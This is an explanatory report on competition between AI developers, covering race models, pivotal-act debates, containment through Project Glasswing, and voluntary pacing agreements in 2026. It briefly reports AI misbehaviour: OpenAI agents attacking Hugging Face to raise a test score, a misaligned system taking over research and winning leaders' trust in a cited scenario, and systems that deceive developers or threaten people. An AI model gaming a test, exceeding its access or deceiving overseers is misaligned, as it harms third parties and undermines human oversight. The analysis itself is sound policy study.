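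Trailing players may have played Unsafe for reasons other than fear of falling behind. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 more per round. In a real race, an accident can ruin a developer whether it was first or third to market. The players also could not hurt anyone else, so the experiment cannot show how people would balance their own profit against harm to others, which is the choice that matters most in deployment.

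### When language models play the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on the same race, in games with two to five players. The team includes both researchers from the human experiment. All players chose at the same time, and a separate program calculated the results.

The team first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 short questions about its rules, payoffs and current state. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic could change their later moves, and so could changing the answer labels, even though the rules stayed the same. A model that plays Unsafe may therefore have misjudged the situation rather than weighed the risk and accepted it.

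The models followed different strategies. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond differently to the risk, to their rivals' moves and to being behind. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower how often the models chose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues describe these findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The findings are weak evidence about how AI systems would act if companies let them make decisions in a real race.

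### Why the answers differ

The theories and experiments give quite different answers about what makes a leader safer:

| Source | Larger lead | Fewer rivals | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safer | Usually safer | Usually less safe |
| Tan | Safer if monitoring confirms the lead | Does not change the main result | Safer early, less safe near the end |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Can be less willing to slow | Two firms only | Easier to keep a safe pace |
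| Human experiment | Weak and mixed evidence | Two players only | Not varied |
| Language-model experiment | Depends on the model | No steady trend | Correct arithmetic can change choices |

The two models reach different conclusions about a larger lead because they reward the leader differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only finishing first matters, so a leader gains nothing from a wide margin and can give up any spare lead to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more in every period that it stays ahead, so giving up its lead to improve safety costs it money.

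Commercial AI seems closer to the second case, since companies sell each new model and none has yet won outright. But an actor that expects the first superintelligent system to decide the whole race may behave more like a team in the first model. A six-month lead could therefore make one developer more careful and another more determined to stay ahead.

In models where firms compete for a single prize, having fewer rivals helps because each firm has less to gain from extra speed. But Tan's main result requires only one rival who is certain to deploy, so merging ten laboratories into two would not remove the suicide region if those two distrusted each other as much as before.

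The models differ on the effect of information because they differ in what a firm can do with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only make it cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond later, which gives its rival a reason not to cheat. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from success, but thinks it could set off a sprint once one side sees the other about to win.

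For a similar reason, the models differ on whether the threat of a larger disaster encourages restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up, so a greater danger gives it a reason to pause. In Tan's model, one player's restraint does not change the danger, so the danger does not affect its choice. Which model is more realistic depends largely on how far behind the next developer is and whether it would also pause if the leader did.

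### What the models leave out

None of these models represents bargaining between the players in any detail, although the gains from a deal could be large. In the first example above, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the leader can expect 0.2 and the follower nothing. If the leader instead took full precautions and gave the follower a quarter of the prize, the leader would get 0.75 and the follower 0.25, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements and mergers as ways out of the race, but their model does not cover how the teams would reach or enforce one.

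The models simplify inspection too. In Han's model, customers discover unsafe development with a fixed probability, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms see each other's progress perfectly after a fixed delay. Real inspectors make mistakes and may see only part of a company's work. A developer can also hide a project, or disagree with the inspectors about whether its system is dangerous.

Most of the models also don't let actors learn from smaller accidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only possible accident permanently ends both firms' profits. Tan argues that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But under Tan's own formula, if an accident convinced both players that their systems had a 25% chance of being safe instead of 50%, the prize needed to make them deploy would double from 2 to 4. That might be enough to delay a deployment,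 though not to eliminate the suicide region.

The most important omission from these models is what followers do after the first system is deployed. Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when one team builds the AI, and Tan's ends when one player deploys it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a careless company one step behind adds no risk of its own. These three models help explain why the first system might be unsafe, but they are much less helpful for understanding a case where the leader deploys a safe system and a follower copies it eight months later without the precautions.

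## Could the first developer stop or contain the others on its own?

A leader whose own system is safe can use its advantage to stop followers from deploying, win their customers, or build defences against whatever they release, without waiting for a treaty or a new law. All three options need more help from other people than they first seem to.

### Stopping everyone else by force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* asked whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overrule everyone else. That depends on how fast its systems improve compared with the length of its lead. If they went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, a lead of a few months would be enough. If this took years, several projects would make the transition at about the same time, and none could overrule the rest.

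The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first team to align a very powerful system would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, sets out the usual argument for it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022):

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
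2. If the first group builds a safe system but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually.
3. So the first group should use its system to shut down the other projects by force.

Critch accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. One commenter under his post says that supporters may doubt that a pivotal act would succeed, but think regulation is even less likely to work. Another points out that calling this a job for the United Nations does not help someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care.

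Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that alignment succeeds and AI systems do what their owners tell them. If nobody stops these systems from spreading, more and more people will own one that can improve itself. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, because whoever secretly builds up strength and attacks first probably wins. Even if most owners hope for peace, one vicious owner could cause extinction or a permanent dystopia.

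Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely. As an invented example, if each of five owners had a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 5% in one year and 63% over twenty years. With a hundred owners, it would be 63% in the first year.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the first attacker wins. Herd cites an analysis by Eli Tyre in which a pivotal act is needed only if conflict between AI systems favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if an attacker can prepare with few resources or in secret. If preparing took years of visible construction, the other owners could respond in time.

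Herd also doubts that the leader could carry out a pivotal act safely. If AI improves gradually, the first capable system would have to rely on fairly conventional sabotage and then monitor the world for new projects. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. He nevertheless came to think the first groups would probably try. He hopes they will instead declare a global moratorium and share the benefits of their systems widely.

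In a simple model by the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, an attacker succeeds if it can prepare in less time than the defender's lag plus the defender's own preparation time. If the defender is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare easily succeeds. If the defender is only 15 days behind, it is ready on day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late.

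By this measure, a lead of several months looks like more than enough. But this result relies on the model's least plausible assumption, that an attack can permanently disable an unprepared rival. A real leader would also have to stop every later project and find every copy of the open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### How the plan could backfire

Critch argues that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that plans to shut down its rivals has to recruit people who can accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other organisations have less reason to trust it or work with it. Within the company, colleagues may suspect that employees who disagree will betray the plan. If the company builds a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves, which makes a rash decision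 more likely.

The plan would also make rivals race harder, even if it were secret. Employees change jobs, so competitors would learn that the leader was willing to interfere with their property, and they would want to avoid being at its mercy. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, enmity between teams leads them to take fewer precautions. The plan could therefore raise the risk of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, even if the company never acted on it.

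The first developer would also have to trust its new system to direct a huge and hostile operation. Critch warns that the system might be deceiving its developers in ways they don't understand.

Critch thinks the three-step argument wrongly assumes that the company must do everything itself. Before it has the most advanced systems, he argues, it will have others impressive enough to convince influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help to regulate AI. He wants humanity to be able to shut down an out-of-control system in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan the shutdown. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes reaching safety through many actions by many people and institutions. This requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risks.

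Events in 2026 partly support Critch's expectation about outsiders. After Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to models that were good at finding software flaws, the American government launched the Gold Eagle programme to get such flaws fixed faster. Companies and foundations announced at least five joint projects within two months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. So demonstrating a capability can prompt powerful institutions to act quickly. But these projects repair software and don't stop a follower from deploying an unsafe system.

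One participant in the discussion under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a post on the term's meaning and misuse, argues that we can't tell from general rules such as "heroism never makes a big difference" whether advanced AI is an exception. This is a good reply to general scepticism, but it doesn't address Critch's more specific worries about how rivals and staff would react. A commenter under Critch's follow-up suggests that the real dispute is whether any workable plan avoids steps that are now politically unthinkable. The commenter adds that, on one possible reading, neither side can currently name such a plan.

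### The danger of one actor with no rivals

A successful pivotal act would leave nobody able to correct the actor that carried it out. A company powerful enough to close laboratories that foreign governments protect could also ignore its shareholders and its own country's courts and voters. If it had misjudged the safety of its system, no rival would be strong enough to contain the damage. A state with that much power would be no easier to hold to account, and its enemies might sabotage its project before it gained that power.

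The first developer's good intentions would not be much protection. Herd observes that people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole, so they will probably build systems that obey them. Even a trustworthy founder could be succeeded by someone worse with the same power.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful systems would be safer than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system dominates, there is a 10% chance that it is friendly. If there are a hundred, about ten will be friendly and can form alliances on humanity's behalf. They accept that people could become casualties if the systems kept fighting one another.

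Herd's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because each additional owner is another possible attacker. Ten friendly systems out of a hundred would help if they could limit what the other ninety do, but not if any one of the ninety could kill everyone.

### Taking the followers' customers

A leader could compete with followers instead of attacking them. If its safe system is better and cheaper than theirs, customers have little reason to buy anything else. Suppose a follower has trained a system and has 100 million customers, each of whom costs it $4 a month to serve. The leader's prices then determine what the follower can charge:

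| Monthly price the follower can charge | Follower's monthly profit from sales |
|---|---|
| $10 | $600 million |
| $5 | $100 million |
| $3 | −$100 million |

At $5, the follower keeps selling, because stopping would not recover the money it spent on training. At $3, it does better to stop selling, but it still has the system and could use it for its own research or trading, publish it, or give its government access.

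The follower could also sell to customers whom the leader turns away. A careful leader refuses dangerous work, such as helping people break into computer networks, however well it pays. Undercutting the follower's prices therefore has the least effect on the market for this work, which matters most for safety.

Low prices do more to prevent a follower's next system than to stop its current one, because a follower that expects to sell at $3 will struggle to persuade investors to pay for a successor. This works only on followers that depend on sales, since a state can fund a project that loses money. The leader also has to cover its own costs, and Anthropic, with its operating loss and its commitments for computing power, is poorly placed to sell below cost for years.

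Selling a system widely also makes distillation easier. One compromise is to sell the model's results without giving customers general access to it. In August 2026, Anthropic let business customers have its Mythos 5 model scan their code, but gave them only the findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives a follower much less to learn from, but it limits the model to a few approved jobs, so it cannot replace a general-purpose rival.

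The first developer could discourage some companies from building their own systems by licensing its safe system to them. It could require certain precautions and end the contract if a company didn't take them. That would suit a bank or a software company that only wants a good product. It is less likely to satisfy a government that fears depending on a foreign supplier, or a laboratory whose whole business is building such systems.

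Sharing safety methods is probably the most promising of these commercial options, because it doesn't require followers to give anything up. The firm in the earlier example would not pay $2 billion a month for a precaution, but it would adopt it out of self-interest if the leader gave away tools that cut the cost to $0.5 billion. Sharing fails when even the cheaper precaution costs a follower more than it saves, which is likely for a small company with little to lose.

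A merger gives the leader direct control over a rival's system if the rival's owners agree to sell. Followers can also merge with each other. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), two companies about a month behind the leader merge, partly because they fear its poor safety practices. The American government then makes the leader sell most of its computing power to the merged company. The scenario is only an illustration, but it reasonably suggests that a leader cannot assume it will be the buyer.

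### Can safe AI copy whatever unsafe AI does?

If followers deploy unsafe systems anyway, safe systems might still be able to contain them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines one argument that they could. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI, and copy its strategy. Each group should then expect to end up with about as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people would keep about 99% of all influence.

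The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some games, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano's version assumes that people with safe AI can copy any strategy that unsafe AI uses to gain influence. This influence has to be flexible, like money or knowledge, because people have not yet decided what they want in the long run.

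Christiano discusses several ways this assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment remains unsolved or makes systems less capable. People could then see what an unsafe system was doing but have no safe system able to do the same. A high safety tax therefore endangers everyone, as well as burdening the developer.

People are also physically fragile. An unaligned system could threaten them with something that would not harm it, such as a disease, and they might have no equally serious counter-threat. Persuasion may be similarly one-sided if machines become much better at persuading people than people are at persuading machines.

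Some people may not compete for long-term influence. They might care mainly about the near future, or hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Christiano thinks unaligned AI may gain only a one-time advantage from people caring less about the long term, though that advantage could be large.

If a profit-maximising follower earns more by fixing prices, a safe system that obeys the law cannot copy it, so the safe system's owner will grow more slowly unless the authorities catch the follower. Strategy-stealing therefore depends on laws that make the most harmful strategies unprofitable.

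The argument is also only about who holds influence in the long run, and doesn't cover how many people get hurt in the meantime. Even if people kept 99% of the world's resources, whoever controlled the other 1% could still kill a hundred million of them.

### Why defence is easier in some fields than others

How much damage a small unsafe actor can do depends on the balance between attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggesting that, in computer security, the attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little, but the defender may have it when both invest more.

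To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has not fixed. If each side finds one flaw at random, there is a 99% chance that they find different ones and the attack succeeds. If the defender fixes 90 flaws and the attacker finds ten, the attacker still has about a 67% chance of finding an unfixed one. If the defender fixes all 100, the attack fails. Defence therefore gives limited protection until nearly all the flaws are fixed, when it becomes very effective.

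The defender does better if both sides use similar tools. Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, complained in May 2026 that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, which had made the project's private security list almost unmanageable. These duplicates suggest that an attacker with similar tools would find many of the flaws that defenders already know about. Defenders benefit only if they fix those flaws before the attacker uses them.

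Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A programmer can send one fix to millions of computers within hours, but there is no similarly fast way to protect people from a new disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines came into use about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. A leader that started work on a vaccine only after a follower's system had helped somebody cause an outbreak would be too late for many of the victims.

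Defenders have some advantages in biology. Cleaner indoor air, good masks and early detection work against many diseases, so governments can prepare without knowing which one will come. An attacker also needs materials and practical skill, which an AI system cannot provide just by answering questions. But the protections have to be in place before an attack, and an AI company cannot install them in other people's buildings.

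### Giving defenders a head start in 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the best real test of containment so far. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws in their software before others had a similar model. The organisations included Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more.

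The early results were impressive where organisations could repair their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A separate Anthropic tool, which uses a less capable, generally available model, helped businesses patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

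Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often look after. By May, the volunteers and other maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the position on 2 November, counting flaws of every severity:

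| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers in May. The total more than tripled in under six months, but by November maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. They had patched roughly 90 a month since the launch, and at that rate patching the rest would take about four years. The estimate is rough because some reports will turn out to be mistaken or too minor to need a patch.

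In an independent count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, 15 more than in September. The register and the dashboard record fixes differently, so the true number may be closer to 629. VulnCheck also sells security products. Still, by either count, AI is finding possible flaws far faster than people are fixing them.

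The quality of the reports also varied. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so the 94% confirmation rate overstates how many were useful. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as minor ones, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

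It is hard to tell how much safer the programme made people. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, or that attackers needed longer to exploit the flaws. The count also excludes undetected attacks.

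Anthropic's head start may also have been smaller than it claimed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had, and keeping Mythos private would have given defenders little extra time. Paying people to find and fix flaws would still have been useful.

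More programmers would probably help more than a better model. Anthropic said in October that a lack of people to check findings was holding it back. Red Hat and its parent company IBM, by contrast, backed a project called Lightwell with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. It fixed more than 400 new flaws in widely used Java software between June and October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Those figures come from the company, and 400 is small compared with the number of flaws AI is finding.

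### What each option would need

For force to work, the leader would need a decisive strategic advantage before its followers caught up, and the ability to keep every later project from starting. Its own system would have to be safe, and the people in charge would have to remain trustworthy when nobody could remove them. A few months' lead with systems that still mostly assist human researchers is far from enough. Planning to use force could also make rivals less careful, so a leader has good reason not to try.

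Competition could contain followers only if they needed customers and few buyers wanted what a careful leader refuses to sell. Those conditions may hold for some private companies, but they do not hold for a state project or for someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model. Cheap safety tools could help with more of these actors, because even a follower that ignores the leader's prices may want to protect its own staff and networks.

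Containment would work only if safe systems were at least roughly as capable as unsafe ones, defence were practical against every kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe, and the owners of vulnerable systems acted on warnings. In software, the first developer can do a lot by finding flaws and paying for repairs. Against biological attacks, it would have to persuade governments to prepare well in advance, because developing a vaccine and vaccinating the world could take longer than its lead lasts.

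## Can developers restrain one another by agreement?

Rivals can keep an agreement that no court enforces if they expect to deal with each other for long enough and can quickly see who breaks it. The leading American developers fell short of those conditions in 2026. They endorsed a slower pace, and some gave outside evaluators access, but they kept releasing new models. Customers also sued four of them, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

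### How repetition can sustain restraint

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two developers each get 3 if both hold a system back and 1 if both deploy. If only one deploys, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they face this choice only once, both deploy. Now suppose they face it every month, and each holds back until the other deploys, then deploys every month from then on.

Let *w* be the weight a developer gives next month's payoff relative to this month's. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 this month.

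1. Holding back for good is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).
2. Deploying now brings 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
3. Holding back is worth at least as much when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

This assumes that the rival notices immediately and responds the next month. If cheating goes undetected for *k* months, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

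| Months of cheating before the rival responds | Weight needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A developer also cares less about next month if the race might be over by then. With a weight of 0.95 and a 10% chance each month that the race ends, the effective weight is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That is enough for restraint to hold if the rival would respond to cheating within four months, but not if it would take five. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as developers come to believe that someone is about to win.

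Even a high enough weight doesn't guarantee restraint, because two developers who each expect the other to deploy will still deploy. Some developers would never join at all. The typical rival Karnofsky describes prefers a world where everybody deploys to one where everybody waits, so no amount of patience makes waiting attractive to it.

Permanent retaliation would also end the agreement if one developer wrongly suspected the other of cheating. Retaliating for only two months would let the agreement resume, but it raises the weight that developers must place on future payoffs from 0.5 to about 0.62. In both cases, the punisher would have to deploy systems it considers dangerous, so its rival may doubt that it would retaliate.

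Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to the numbers in the game:

| Condition | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint restraint pays more | Raising 3 to 4 cuts the required weight to 0.25 |
| Low advantage | Cheating pays less | Cutting 5 to 4 reduces it to 0.33 |
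| Shared downside | Joint deployment pays less | Cutting 1 to 0 reduces it to 0.40 |
| Low exposure | Being the only one to hold back costs less | The required weight stays at 0.5 |

The remaining condition is trust that the other side will cooperate. Exposure determines how much trust a developer needs before it takes the first step. At a weight of 0.9, with cheating visible at once, holding back is worth trying if there is at least a 6% chance that the rival will do the same. If the developer lost 10 by holding back alone, instead of earning nothing, that chance would have to be at least 41%.

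### Promises with a way out

OpenAI made the most generous promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival met that description. It has kept competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to put more weight on safety. OpenAI's priorities also seem to have changed. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Sam Altman published in April 2026 focus less on a future general intelligence and more on present-day politics and power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) treats power in the hands of a small group as one of the outcomes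 to worry about. The old promise fits poorly with that concern, because helping one project finish first would make that outcome more likely.

Later commitments explicitly depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's safety framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safeguards may also depend on whether others adopt them.

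Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made a firmer promise, to test each model for dangerous abilities and hold it back until the safeguards were good enough. But Anthropic has revised the policy several times. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before building a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and had since defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. It had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

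In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the new policy never requires a model to pass a test before release. Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous work, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. It also promises to match competitors' strong safety measures, unless it makes a considerable effort and fails.

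Although the change is partly a retreat, in theory a promise to match rivals' precautions rewards them for taking some. If a developer holds back whatever its rivals do, they can take its customers without consequence and have no reason to reciprocate. The exception for a lost lead is harder to defend. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise to delay may lapse when competition makes it most necessary. Anthropic also decides for itself when the exception applies.

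### From a petition to an accord

In their July 2026 petition, employees of the leading companies described the problem much as the theory does, referring to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

An accident that month made the idea more respectable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman, usually a supporter of fast development, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

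On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed pacing, which he defined as taking enough time to make each model safe without halting training. He had two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of badly behaved agents could take over much of the internet. He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His plan had three steps:

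1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably, though *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the three as endorsing "variations" of the idea. Nobody set a speed limit or a date.

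OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed the talks a few days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the companies were planning an industry standards body, and that Altman reportedly told his employees it could not depend on the American government to lead. President Trump was calling the safety concerns a "hoax" at the time.

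Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may still help with trust, because a signatory that refuses to admit an auditor now breaks a public promise. But it doesn't commit any company to slow down.

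### Evaluators as a way to catch cheating

Embedded evaluators could strengthen an agreement more than the other promises, because they could shorten the time before rivals discover cheating. If an evaluator cut that time from six months to one, the weight needed for restraint would fall from 0.89 to 0.50. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

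The evaluators would need to see training as well as finished models, and to tell somebody outside the company what they found. Reporting is hard, as METR's study of Anthropic shows, because the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version is what a competitor would want when deciding whether to slow down. Evaluators could instead publish only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, but the limit would have to be precise enough to check.

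The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised. He thinks this is because protecting trade secrets is costly and inconvenient, even for a company that means well.

Another concern is whether evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law. It is some reassurance that METR concluded Anthropic's own risk report had understated the acceleration. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This direct contract is more worrying, because Accenture could lose $200 million a year if it displeased Anthropic.

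### What the companies did after September

The record of the autumn mixes real restraint with business as usual:

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes pacing and Altman agrees to match the evaluators | |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models; six companies sign the Accord | |
| 9 November | | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic |
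| By 26 November | | Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 from OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model; OpenAI proposes shared limits | |

These releases show that agreeing with Amodei cost the companies little in sales that autumn. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace in October also gives no sign that development had slowed. The releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise, since Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models and the companies may have trained some of them before he wrote.

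Anthropic went further by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News reports that the company is meanwhile moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI. The delay does not depend on what competitors do, whereas in the summer Anthropic had said it would expect to join a pause if others verifiably did the same.

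Tech Trenches questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original date or can see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, when it listed its safety measures among the risks to its business, so the announcement was less new than it looked. But a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

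Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is a small sacrifice. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one, for example, Anthropic would lose only a little over two days of progress, because researchers can keep using the old model during the wait. Alignment and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require a much longer wait of every frontier developer.

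The rule does at least cover companies' internal use of their systems. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that restraint has to include such use. In the scenario it cites, a misaligned system takes over AI research and wins the trust of company and government leaders years before it harms the public. A rule that only delayed sales would come too late. But agreements that cover internal use, though more useful, are also harder to check, because rivals can observe a product launch much more easily than what a company does internally.

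### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

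OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, which are commercially sensitive.

A common measure is useful because developers can't keep to a limit that each defines differently. Amodei welcomed the idea for this reason. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its system much more capable while staying below an agreed threshold. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

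The proposal also leaves out most of what the repeated game requires. It doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what happens to a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI acknowledged part of this difficulty when it pointed out that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that, without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down on its own can't tell whether others are slowing down too.

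### Can good practice spread by itself?

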